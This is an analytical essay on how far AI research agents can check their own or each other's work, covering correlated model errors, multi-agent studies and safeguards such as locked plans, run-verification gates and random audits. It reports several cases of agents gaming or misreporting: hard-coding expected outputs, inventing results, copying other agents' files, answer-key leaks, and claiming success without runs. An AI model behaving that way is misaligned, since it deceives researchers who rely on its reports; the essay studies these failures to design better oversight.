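Each of the 310 tasks in *Replica* gives an agent a paper on machine learning or on AI applied to science, with one results figure removed. The agent has an hour and part of one graphics processor to run the experiment, scaled down if necessary, and redraw the figure. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model called Faraday on 242 of these tasks. On the other 68, it scored 6% higher on average than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% higher than GPT-5.5, which were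 recent models in August 2026. Faraday was more likely to implement the mechanism described in the paper, while the larger models sometimes hard-coded the expected output.

In this comparison, GPT-5.5 was one of the competitors, wrote code for Faraday, and judged the results. Human experts broadly agreed with its verdicts, so the ranking is probably sound, but few scientists would accept such an arrangement in a replication done by humans.

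Tests in other sciences have been harder for agents. In ReplicationBench, a 2025 benchmark built from astrophysics papers, the best models scored below 20%. Models have improved for more than a year since then, so that score is a poor guide to current systems.

These benchmarks also don't measure how often an agent would confirm a false finding, and newer models won't change that. Kohler and colleagues used papers that people had already reproduced, and *Replica* uses well-known papers and gives credit for supporting the paper's claim. The scores therefore show only how well an agent confirms findings that are probably true. A reader needs both rates to judge how strongly a pass supports a finding. A benchmark for replicators should include findings that are known to be false, and the agent shouldn't be told which they are.

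### Programs that failed together

Even a perfectly capable replicator is little use if it repeats the producer's mistakes. Engineers faced this problem long before language models. To make critical software safer, they proposed having several teams write the same program separately and using the output that most of the programs produced. If the teams' errors were independent, two programs would seldom fail on the same input.

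John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile defence problem, without working together. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some parts of the problem were hard, and different students made mistakes on those same parts.

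This also explains why agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence, even though two copies rarely write identical text. Suppose half of the errors in an agent's work are slips that a reviewing model overlooks 10% of the time, and the other half are subtle flaws that it overlooks 90% of the time. A single reviewer then misses half of all errors. If five reviewers each missed half of the errors independently, all five would miss the same error only 3% of the time. But five copies of the model will all overlook a subtle flaw 59% of the time (0.9^5), and since subtle flaws are half of the errors, the copies together miss about 30% of the total.

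Adding a different model can catch more errors than adding copies of the same one. Suppose another model catches slips equally well but overlooks only half of the subtle flaws. One copy of each model would together miss 23% of the errors, fewer than the five copies would. This advantage depends entirely on the two models having difficulty with different errors.

### How similar are different models' mistakes?

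Different models do make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models, on a test with more options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

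Among the 71 models, a shared developer raised agreement by only 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect. The results imply that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would share about 74% of their wrong answers, an increase of 13.5 points. Among the 349 models, the same difference in accuracy added only about 5 points, less than a shared developer (6.6) or a shared basic design (7.6). Kim and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, which used another measure of similarity and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

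The two conditions for a good replicator therefore conflict, since the models best able to check research are also the most likely to give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A weak checker still isn't preferable, because shared errors become rarer as models improve, even though they make up a larger proportion of the errors that remain. Suppose two weaker models are both wrong on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, which is 12% of all questions. If two stronger models are both wrong on 5% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 74% of those, they share an error on 3.7% of all questions.

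Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, because two good models that both give the right answer are then counted as sharing a mistake. This would affect accurate models most. Most questions about research also aren't multiple choice, so models have more ways to differ.

Forecasting avoids the problem of faulty answer keys, because events determine the correct answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The errors of each pair had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, even though the models came from three different companies. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. By the formula for the effective number of checks, three models with an average correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation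 of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from other research on other questions. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

### Many analysts, one dataset

Multiple-choice questions and forecasts are only partly like research, where the analyst also has to choose a method. *Many-analyst studies* examine those choices by giving many teams the same data and question. In a 2018 study, 29 teams tested whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they were, and nine did not.

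AI analysts disagree too. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran about 5,000 analyses with four models on three datasets, including the one on referees. They specified what each agent had to estimate, but not how. The results still varied widely, and in the dataset on television news and political views they included effects in both directions.

Prompts also influenced the conclusions. Some described the hypothesis as implausible, while others encouraged the agent to search for support. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under the prompt that pushed hardest for confirmation than under the most sceptical one. A second system is therefore a poor independent check if the original team writes its instructions.

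A separate AI auditor read the full record of every analysis and rejected a third of them, some because the agent had invented its results. In pilot runs, some agents had reported the published finding about referees from memory instead of analysing the data. The audit removed such failures, but the analyses that passed still disagreed. The auditor used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models that did the analyses. With neutral prompts, it rejected 5% of the analyses by Sonnet and 19% to 29% of those by the other models. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, but an auditor that preferred work like its own would produce the same pattern.

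Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, repeated the design of a study in which 164 teams of finance researchers tested six hypotheses about a stock market. That study took about 27 years of human labour. Gao and Xiao gave six similar hypotheses and ten years of trading data to 150 AI agents, which finished in about 25 hours for $1,558. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran 100 agents and Claude Opus 4.6 ran 50.

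The agents' estimates differed widely. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found that it had grown by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it had fallen by 4.6%. In the human study, the spread between teams was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. Among the agents, it ranged from 0.6 to 15 times that uncertainty, depending on the hypothesis. The two studies used different data, so this does not show that agents disagree more than people. On the immigration question, which allows a more direct comparison, Miao and colleagues found that opposite beliefs led to a somewhat smaller gap between agents' results than between people's.

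The agents used a narrower range of methods than the human teams. All 150 fitted a trend line with the same standard technique, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of the human teams had chosen. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. Methods also differed between models. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one family of measures and all 50 Opus agents used another.

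If 50 Opus agents agree about market efficiency, they have made the same choice 50 times. Running many copies of a model reveals only the uncertainty from choices on which the copies differ. Adding Sonnet, which chose a different measure, would reveal that the measure matters. Both models chose the same trend line, so comparing them would not reveal whether that choice matters.

A model from another company would expose some, but not all, of these habits. Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 agents running on OpenAI models, and 34 measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Both companies' agents reported a median fall of 6.2% a year in trading costs, where the measure was less ambiguous. That agreement is better evidence than agreement among copies of one model, but it could still depend on an assumption that both companies' models share.

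### Agents that see each other's work

Agreement is also weaker evidence if the checker has already seen the answer. Gao and Xiao had other agents review each analysis and then let the agent that wrote it revise it, but the spread of results hardly changed. When the agents instead saw the five highest-rated reports, the spread among agents using the same kind of measure shrank by 80% to 99%.

The agents seem to have been copying. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, the agents should have moved in one direction. In trial runs without strict separation, some agents found other agents' files and copied them.

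Separate agents are more useful when their job is to look for errors. Gao and Xiao built a second system in which one agent lists the reasonable ways to analyse a published study, another rejects the invalid ones, a third runs the rest, and a fourth reviews the code. They applied it to ten management journal studies at a median cost of $56 per study. The system reproduced the original estimates of all ten, but for two of them, no valid alternative analysis supported the published conclusion. The reviewing agents found five errors serious enough to block the results and about 40 other major ones. In one case, an agent had mislabelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, and a reviewing agent caught this before any human had looked.

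A list of possible choices drawn up in advance can miss some that agents make. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 analytical decisions that Bertran and colleagues extracted from their agents' work did not fit the fixed list of categories, and one of those decisions changed a conclusion.

A larger project found similar numbers of errors. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), an AI auditor checked other agents' reanalyses of finance papers. In its first round, it found errors that made the estimates unreliable for 49 papers and serious problems with some results or their interpretation for 186. After an average of 1.7 rounds per paper, 108 serious findings remained unresolved, though only 14 could change an estimate.

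A second agent catches many of the first one's errors, but nobody knows how many both agents miss, because the counts include only errors that at least one of them noticed. Estimating the number missed requires planting known errors or checking a sample by other means.

### A society of 936 agents

The broadest test so far of AI systems checking each other produced some evidence of that kind. *A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and 41 co-authors, preprint, 19 November 2026) describes 936 agents that wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks. Maier (2026) describes the experiment in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. The experiment began with one laboratory and grew to five and then 35. People chose the topics and supplied computers and money, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

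The agents published their work on a shared server, reviewed each other's studies, and exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had set up. They also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. Most of the experiments used fairly small language models, so another agent could check a result by running the code, which makes checking easier than in most fields of science.

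In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims. They made 32 corrections, all before publication and often within hours of the claim. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often. These findings fit the idea that an agent's stake in a result depends on what its environment rewards.

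In the last week, one laboratory founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for a total of $52.65, or about four cents each. When its referees stopped because their credit had run out, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it had found a serious gap between code and claim in each:

- One study's checking program looked up the answer key.
- Another study's prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
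- A third study's script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Less than two minutes after the editor sent out a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, the study's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant.

Referees that read only the text did much worse. They noticed the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those openly described the limitation. Flawed drafts were only 1.1 times as likely as corrected ones to draw the objection, and corrected drafts were only 1.2 times as likely as flawed ones to avoid it. These ratios are imprecise with so few drafts, but both are close to 1, so the verdicts gave little indication of whether a draft was flawed.

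The text-only referees were still useful for suggesting what to test, but someone else had to run the tests. An editor turned 276 of their criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, compared with 24 of the 120 they had called minor.

Running the code did not help with interpretation. Agents recomputed many headline numbers from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. Yet 68% of the 552 abstracts reporting a null result wrongly presented the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded server as a "collapse" in performance. The agents also shared blind spots because many of them ran on the same family of models.

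*Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, a 2026 article in Times Higher Education, reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than that of humans. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds because the ratings came from two Gemini models that read only the text. The preprint found that all 21 text-only judging set-ups it tested failed a simple check with scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human ones.

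The agents were less inventive than people. On the largest topic, how models can keep learning without forgetting, 20% of the agents' papers introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 90% of papers accepted at major conferences. A replicator doesn't need to invent a method, but it may need to think of an explanation that the original team overlooked. Other scientists' measurements of dust discredited BICEP2's result, and checking numbers against files would not have exposed the problem.

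### Ranking the possible replicators

Whether an AI system counts as an outsider depends on which system it is. For the same task, the evidence suggests this order, from least to most independent:

| Replicator | Errors it can catch | Errors it probably shares with the producer |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy of the same model | Slips that vary between runs | Anything the model does consistently |
| Different model, same developer | Habits of one model, such as Opus's choice of measure | Errors from training that the developer's models have in common |
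| Model from another developer | Habits of one developer's models | Mistakes that most capable models make |
| Human team working without AI | Assumptions that AI models share | Habits of the field, and errors on problems that are hard for everyone |

Some steps between the rows add more than others. Changing the model takes little effort and exposes the choices that a single model always makes, so a fresh copy of the same model is hard to justify as the only replicator. Changing the developer as well adds less than one might expect, given the small differences that Kim and colleagues found. It is still worth doing for important checks, because another company has different incentives and may reward its models for different things in training. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 036* that MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents, already draws its reviewers from different model families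 where it can.

Separate roles alone are not enough. Torres also describes a protein design competition entry by a team in which some agents did the work and others reviewed it. The reviewers helped, but they could not guarantee correct results because the agents shared assumptions.

A human team adds the most independence, but it is slower and far more expensive. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce one economics study, while the agents that Kohler and colleagues tested cost between $1 and $8 per paper where costs were recorded. People also make more mistakes in routine work, as the attempts to reproduce the immigration article showed. An AI system is now probably the better choice for rerunning code. The extra independence of a human team matters most for judging whether the experiment measured the right thing.

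A human team can also easily lose its independence without noticing. If it asks a chatbot to read the code, it may take on the chatbot's blind spots, and if the producer used the same model, the team is no longer very independent of the producer.

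## Which safeguards make self-verification more trustworthy?

Outside human teams are slow and expensive, so it would help if safeguards could make a producer's check of its own work nearly as informative as an outside check. A safeguard is useful if it lowers *b*, the probability that a checker confirms a finding regardless of the data, but each safeguard lowers *b* only for certain kinds of error.

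### Registering the plan

Preregistration helps prevent flexible analysis and optional stopping, but it does less to prevent selective reporting, since a team can register a study and never publish it. A *registered report* also addresses selective reporting, because a journal reviews the researchers' plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports. If both groups tested equally plausible ideas, more than nine in ten negative results in the ordinary literature must have gone unreported or been turned into positive ones before publication. That estimate is probably too high, because many of the registered reports were replications,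 and researchers may choose the format for ideas they doubt. Still, the ideas would have to differ greatly in plausibility to explain the whole gap.

The equivalent for an AI research agent would be an operator who approves the plan, publishes every outcome and rewards the agent for the quality of the test. The society of 936 agents partly did this by giving negative results the same credit as positive ones, but that was not a controlled experiment.

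### Four laboratories that repeated each other's discoveries

*High replicability of newly-discovered social-behavioral findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023; since retracted) is the most direct attempt to test how the gap between insiders and outsiders changes when everyone follows strict rules. Four laboratories at American universities each ran pilot studies on subjects such as advertising and political judgement, then put forward four findings that looked promising.

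The discovering laboratory first ran a confirmatory test with about 1,500 participants. All four laboratories, including the discoverer, then repeated the experiment with about 1,500 participants each. They had agreed to do so whatever the confirmatory test showed, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Social behavioral findings can be highly replicable*. In total, the project ran 16 confirmatory tests and 64 replications, 48 of them by outside laboratories, with about 120,000 participants. The outside laboratories worked from written methods and shared materials, and the project discouraged them from asking the discoverers for anything beyond essential clarifications.

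Thirteen of the 16 confirmatory tests were significant, and the average effect across all 16 was d = 0.27. The replications succeeded 86% of the time. When another laboratory ran the replication, the effect averaged 97% of its size in the discoverer's confirmatory test, or about d = 0.26. In social priming, by contrast, outside researchers had found practically no effect.

*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper on 24 September 2024. Bak-Coleman and Devezer had shown in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that the project was originally meant to test whether studying an effect makes it shrink. The planned analyses found no such decline, and the project's authors moved most of them to the supplement. The article focused on the success rate, which was not part of the registered plan, but claimed that all its analyses were preregistered. In *of course its preregistered just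 give me a sec*, the statistics blogger Jessica (2023) searched the project's files and found two analysis plans, neither of which seemed to describe the main analysis. In its notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the journal also objected that the authors had selected measures and analyses with knowledge of the data and had reported both incompletely.

The data cannot show that strict rules caused the high success rate, because no laboratory worked without them for comparison and the 16 findings had already done well in pilots. It is unclear how many other pilots failed. The journal later asked the same blogger, Jessica, to review the paper for its investigation, and she reported in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that she had found only a handful of the pilot preregistrations claimed in the paper. The 86% also includes laboratories' repeats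 of their own findings and counts each effect several times, so it is not comparable with the 50% or so from earlier projects. With only 16 findings, 13 successes would fit a true rate anywhere from about 54% to 96%.

The comparison between laboratories is more reliable, because it is close to the question that the project did preregister. The project counted every confirmatory test, including the three that failed, so it did not make the replications look smaller by selecting significant results. The psychologist Malte Elson, one of the reviewers, objected in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* that this made the result unsurprising. But this lack of selection is what matters for self-verification, because it suggests that a team that fixes its plan and reports every outcome can apparently measure its own effect about as accurately as an outsider can.

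The study still can't separate the rival explanations of the usual gap. Insiders and outsiders tested the same findings, followed registered plans and reported every result, so the design removed both bias and the choice of findings. The study counts somewhat against the idea that discoverers have a special skill, because outsiders matched them using written instructions. However, these were online experiments, in which skill can make little difference. Even these conclusions are tentative because the reporting was incomplete.

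*An own-goal in replication science* points out that preregistration revealed the problem. Outsiders could see that the aim had changed because the original plan was dated. But somebody had to compare the plan with the paper, and nobody did until after the reviewers and editors had accepted it.

### Plans that software enforces

An agent that writes its own plan may not follow it. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, 10 of Claude Code's 20 ordinary runs ended with a conclusion that cited a rule from the plan. Only 2 of 20 runs did so when the prompt asked for results that supported the hypothesis. None of the plans from Codex's 20 ordinary runs had a section setting out such a rule.

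Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, took the decision away from the language model. Their system analyses brain scans. Suppose the question is whether a brain region called the hippocampus is smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease. The model writes a plan that names the measurement, the groups, the expected direction, the adjustments for things like age and scanner, and two separate sets of patients. The system locks the plan before anyone reads the outcome data and computes a *hash* from it, a short code that would change if the plan did. Ordinary software then runs the analysis and applies five tests, which Wei and colleagues call gates:

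- The effect must stay significant after a correction for every test tried.
- The groups must not differ in scanner, site or similar recorded variables that the analysis leaves out.
- The study must have at least 80% power to detect a modest effect, by default d = 0.3.
- At least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses must agree.
- The effect must reappear, in the same direction and significantly, in the second set of patients.

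The original planning experiment would fail the power gate, since 100 problems per group give only 56% power at that effect size. If the agent had tried six wordings, the experiment would also fail the correction for multiple tests. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, which turns 3.5% into 21%.

Wei and colleagues tested the system on a benchmark that included 150 claims with a deliberate flaw, such as groups from different scanning sites or randomly shuffled diagnoses. It wrongly supported at most 3% of them, compared with 23% to 38% for language-model judges and simple rules. The language models endorsed claims spoiled by a difference between sites even when they were given evidence of that difference. When the gates audited an existing agent's claims, the agent's rate of false support fell from 23% to zero, without losing any of the claims that the literature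 supported.

At its best, the system also supported 61% of the claims that earlier literature backs, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of at least 61 / 3, or about 20. The alternatives' likelihood ratios could not exceed 1 / 0.23, or 4.3, even if they supported every true claim. A refusal to support a claim is much weaker evidence, because the system also refused at least 39% of the well-supported claims. If it passes 3% of false claims, a refusal lowers a 50% belief that the claim is true only to about 29%.

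The ratio of 20 overstates the gates' general benefit, because Wei and colleagues designed the flawed claims to break the same requirements that the gates enforce. The test shows that software applies rules far more reliably than a language model does, but not how many false claims have flaws that the rules don't cover. For instance, patients often move more in a scanner than healthy volunteers do, which can make their brain tissue look thinner. Movement is not on the confound gate's default list, and it would probably produce the same difference in the second set of patients.

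### Hiding the result until the choices are final

A locked plan is awkward when researchers can't foresee every problem in the data. Blind analysis lets them look at the data while hiding the answer. *Blind analysis* (MacCoun and Perlmutter, 2015) described how physicists do this and urged other fields to adopt it. For example, a program adds a secret number to the measurements or swaps the labels of the groups. The researchers use the altered data to find bugs, decide which data to exclude and settle the analysis. Then they remove the disguise and publish the result. They can't check unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones, because they can't tell which are which until the analysis is settled.

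Blind analysis would be easy to arrange for an agent. In the planning experiment, the operator could shuffle the labels "plan" and "no plan" before handing over the scores, let the agent finish its code, and then have a separate program run that code on the unshuffled file. No one seems to have tested this directly on research agents, but it would probably help, since the agents in the study by Miao and colleagues diverged mainly after they began to see their estimates.

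Shuffling the labels in a dataset will not blind an agent that already knows the answer. In the study by Bertran and colleagues, some agents reported the published finding about referees from memory. Blind analysis is therefore more promising for new data than for famous datasets.

### Held-out data

Another way to give an agent freedom is to let it explore one part of the data and reserve the rest for a final test. This protects against flexible analysis and picking the best result, as long as the agent uses the reserved data only once. If an agent tests 20 useless ideas on the same reserved data, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes in the predicted direction is about 40%.

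*CONFIRM* restricts how a language model can revise an analysis after a claim fails. The model may propose a revised analysis, but it can't change the question, the expected direction, the datasets or the thresholds, and it can't drop an adjustment. Every revision adds to the number of tests that the system corrects for. A revision that passes counts only as exploratory until the system has tested it on data not used in the search.

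The agent must also be unable to reach the reserved material. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives each agent a fresh folder with the task and its observations, but without the answers, the grading code or earlier results. However, the agent's commands still run on a shared computer, so the separate folder may not stop an agent that looks for the answers elsewhere.

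When research uses a language model as a measuring tool, the reserved material can be a model that has not been released yet. Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers settle their prompts and settings on current models, commit to them publicly, and run the real analysis on the next eligible model released, so that they can't tune their prompts to it. This protects only partially, because 26.1% of the errors they studied carried over to the next model. Even if every true finding passed, a true finding would be at most 3.8 times (1 / 0.261) as likely to pass as a false one. Of the six models released after Thomas and colleagues' own preregistration, four still gave a false result with at least one combination of prompt and settings.

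### Counting every run

A record of runs exposes selective reporting only if it is complete, so it has to include runs that crashed. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* keeps them because a system can seem better than it is if technical failures remove its hardest cases from the results. The software around the agent should write the record, so that the agent can't leave anything out. *CONFIRM* compares the number of tests declared in the plan with the number logged and the number fitted, then corrects for multiple testing using the largest of the three.

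Counting the tests an agent runs is not enough if the agent has looked at the data first. An agent could examine a chart, notice that teenagers seem to respond more than adults, and run a single test on teenagers. The log would show only one test, even though the agent chose it after seeing the pattern. *Inference after coding agents* measured this problem in four agents, which were given simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. They reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Some corrected for the number of tests they had considered, but this didn't solve the problem, because the data had influenced which tests they considered.

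The proposed remedy relies on an agent's ability to start again with no memory of its first attempt, which no human team can do. The method draws many smaller samples from the data and reruns the agent on them. It then divides the rate at which the agent picks its original analysis when that analysis looks favourable by the rate at which the agent picks it overall. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the reported p-value by this ratio corrects for the selection. In one application, an agent that had tried to restrain its own search was 2.42 times as likely to pick its analysis again when the result was significant. A multiplier of that size would raise the planning experiment's 3.5% to about 8.5%, which is no longer significant.

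In simulations, the correction brought the false positive rate close to the intended 5%. It requires many extra runs and assumes that the agent's way of choosing is stable. It also can't correct for a person who changes the prompt after seeing a disappointing result, because the extra runs don't repeat that person's decision.

### Refusing claims without a recorded run

Agents sometimes report work they never did, and a record of runs can prevent this too. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, built a system with two gates. Before the agent runs anything, an approval gate checks that the task specifies what would prove success, such as named files and measurements with permitted ranges. Afterwards, a verification gate looks up the run in MLflow, a program that records machine learning experiments. The gate blocks the agent's claim unless the run exists, has finished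 and has produced the required files.

Chen compared three versions of an agent on eight small machine learning tasks, one with no gates, one with a verification gate, and one with both verification and approval gates. All used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without gates, the agent claimed success on all eight tasks and had evidence for none. Chen reports a false claim rate of 25% with the verification gate alone and zero with both gates. But by Chen's own account, the verification gate blocked the claim in both tasks counted in that 25%. The approval gate seems to have prevented wasted work rather than false claims. It also blocked a task because the description contained placeholder text, although the version without the approval gate had completed that task.

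Chen argues that one attempt per task is enough, because a run either exists or doesn't. That is true of the lookup, but an agent may make a false claim on one attempt and not on the next, so eight attempts give little information about how often this happens. Checking that a run exists is still a sound safeguard, and it adds only about 8% to the running time. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) goes a little further by instructing a separate validating agent to judge each step from the changed files and the evidence of real runs, and to reject work that only appears to test something.

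A recorded run shows that an experiment took place, but no gate in EviBound checks whether the experiment supports the conclusion. Even the check that measurements fall within the permitted range is optional.

### Reporting attempts to refute the claim

Fa and Culjak, who had two agents reach opposite conclusions about vitamin D, propose a reporting standard for agents that analyse existing data. Every claim should come with the best attempt to refute it. The agent would suggest other explanations and run the checks most likely to overturn its own conclusion. Journals would require the data analysis in a form that others can run, and reviewers would use their own agents to attack it. Readers should treat the claim as a hypothesis until an experiment has tested it. Researchers have always known that they should try to refute their own claims, but they preferred to spend the time on the next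 paper. With agents, these attempts take almost no effort, so researchers have less excuse for leaving them out.

Fa and Culjak have not tested the standard, but they point to a 2025 system called POPPER, which does part of what it requires. POPPER designs a series of tests that a hypothesis could fail and expresses each result as an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no real effect. The e-values from successive tests can be multiplied, so if three tests give 4, 0.8 and 7, the product is 22.4. When there is no effect, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however many tests the system runs. An agent can therefore stop testing at any point without raising the rate of false positives, which ordinary significance tests don't allow. POPPER did about as well as biologists with doctoral-level training, in much less time. But it works only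 with existing data, and in one case it treated a statistical link in a single type of blood cell as evidence that a gene had a role it did not have.

The standard's weak point is that the agent chooses how to try to refute its own claim. It may choose weak tests without intending to deceive, so it should have to show that each test had a good chance of refuting the claim if the claim were false.

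### An error that passes every gate

None of these rules is designed to catch the flaw in the planning experiment, where the marking program rewards long answers. The table shows how each rule applies to that case.

| Safeguard | Tested on AI agents? | Would it expose the marking program? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan enforced by software | Yes, by Wei and colleagues on brain-imaging claims | No, the plan would specify that program |
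| Blind analysis | No direct test known | No, the marks are wrong before anyone hides the labels |
| Held-out data | Yes, as part of *CONFIRM* | No, the same program marks the new problems |
| Count of runs, or replaying the agent | Yes, in *Inference after coding agents* | No, a single run is enough to produce the error |
| Proof that a run exists | Yes, by Chen on eight tasks | No, the run is real |
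| Attempts to refute the claim | Only in part, by POPPER | Only if the agent thinks of answer length |
| A test by someone other than the maker | No direct test known | Yes, unless the new test also rewards length |

The four laboratories may have had the same problem, because they all used the same materials. One of their findings was that people think it greedier to take three free cookies of the same kind than three different ones. The experiment told participants that the norm was to take one cookie. A reviewer of an earlier version objected that this could mean one in total or one of each kind, and that under the second reading, taking three different cookies would break no rule. If so, the result is more about an ambiguous sentence than about greed. Preregistration and thousands of participants would not remove that ambiguity and could only make the result look more certain.

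A test written by someone else is the only safeguard in the table that replaces the measure. The studies of teaching programmes suggest that replacing the measure can matter a great deal. An agent's operator would ask someone with no stake in the result to write the test, and would not give the agent access to it until the work was finished.

Scientists who write tests for checking AI work can make mistakes too. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) used tests written by scientists to judge how well an AI auditor finds errors in scientific code. Experts who had examined those tests found contradictory instructions, reference answers that nobody could reproduce, and margins so tight that correct solutions failed. Some of the auditor's objections to code that had passed the tests pointed to real differences between the code and the instructions, and others to contradictions in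 the instructions.

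## How should checks be divided between the agent and outsiders?

It usually takes an outsider to expose a flawed measure, but outsiders can't check everything an agent produces. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. That assessment covered one question at one company, and an agent can produce hundreds of findings in the same time. Outsiders should therefore check the findings where their work does the most good, and the agent's own checks can help identify them.

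### Self-checks as a filter

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 findings, of which 400 are true. It checks every finding itself, with a 0.3 probability of confirming it regardless of the data (the bias, *b*). Outside replications have 90% power and a 5% false positive rate.

The self-check passes 372 of the true findings (93%) and 201 of the false ones (33.5%). Outsiders can then replicate the 573 that passed, or ignore the self-check and replicate all 1,000.

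| Procedure | Outside replications | True findings confirmed | False findings confirmed | Share of confirmed findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check only | 0 | 372 | 201 | 65% |
| Outside replication only | 1,000 | 360 | 30 | 92% |
| Self-check, then outside replication | 573 | 335 | 10 | 97% |

The agent's self-check is poor evidence by itself, but it works well as a filter. It saves outsiders 427 replications and removes two thirds of the false findings they would have confirmed. It also rejects 25 true findings that they would have confirmed. To recover those, outsiders would have to replicate all 427 rejected findings, or about 17 for each one recovered.

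The filter also helps when outsiders can run only a limited number of replications. If they choose 200 findings at random from all 1,000, they will confirm 72 true ones on average. If they choose the 200 from the 573 that passed the filter, they will confirm 117.

These figures hold only if the outsiders' errors are unrelated to the agent's. Of the 201 false findings that pass the self-check, about 180 pass because of the bias and 21 by chance. If the outsiders reuse whatever caused the bias, such as the flawed marking program, those 180 will pass again. After both checks, 528 findings remain, of which 66% are true, so the 573 replications have raised the share of true findings by about one percentage point.

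If outsiders share the agent's bias in even one case out of ten, the number of false findings that survive both checks rises from 10 to 27, and the share of surviving findings that are true falls to about 93%. A second AI system could easily share the agent's bias more often than that, since capable models tend to make the same mistakes. An operator with a limited budget should therefore make the outside checks different from the agent's before paying for more of them.

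### Random audits

Nobody knows the agent's *b* in advance, but outsiders can estimate it by replicating a random sample of the findings the agent has confirmed.

Suppose they replicate 60 of the 573. In this example, about 36 of the replications will succeed, or 60%. The share of true findings is slightly different, because replication misses 10% of true findings and passes 5% of false ones. Correcting for both gives

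share true = (0.60 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 65%

The margin of error on the 60% is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 60), or about 12 percentage points, and the correction widens it to about 15. The audit therefore suggests that between 50% and 79% of the agent's confirmed findings are true. That range is wide, but it is enough to distinguish this agent from a much better one with *b* = 0.05, for which about 86% of confirmed findings would be true.

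The false confirmation rate is the share of all false findings that the agent confirmed, so estimating it also requires the number of false findings the agent rejected. If all 427 rejected findings were false, the audit's estimate would be about 32%, with a range from 22% to 40%. The true rate in the example is 33.5%. The estimate is slightly low because 28 of the rejected findings were true. Outsiders could test the assumption that all were false by also replicating a few rejected findings.

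Halving the margin of error takes four times as many replications. However, the margin hardly depends on how many findings the agent has produced, so 60 replications are about as informative for 100,000 findings as for 573. An audit therefore needs to replicate a smaller share of the findings as agents do more research. But audits are bad at catching rare errors. If 1% of an agent's confirmed findings contain a dangerous mistake, a sample of 60 will include none of them 55% of the time. A sample needs about 300 findings to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

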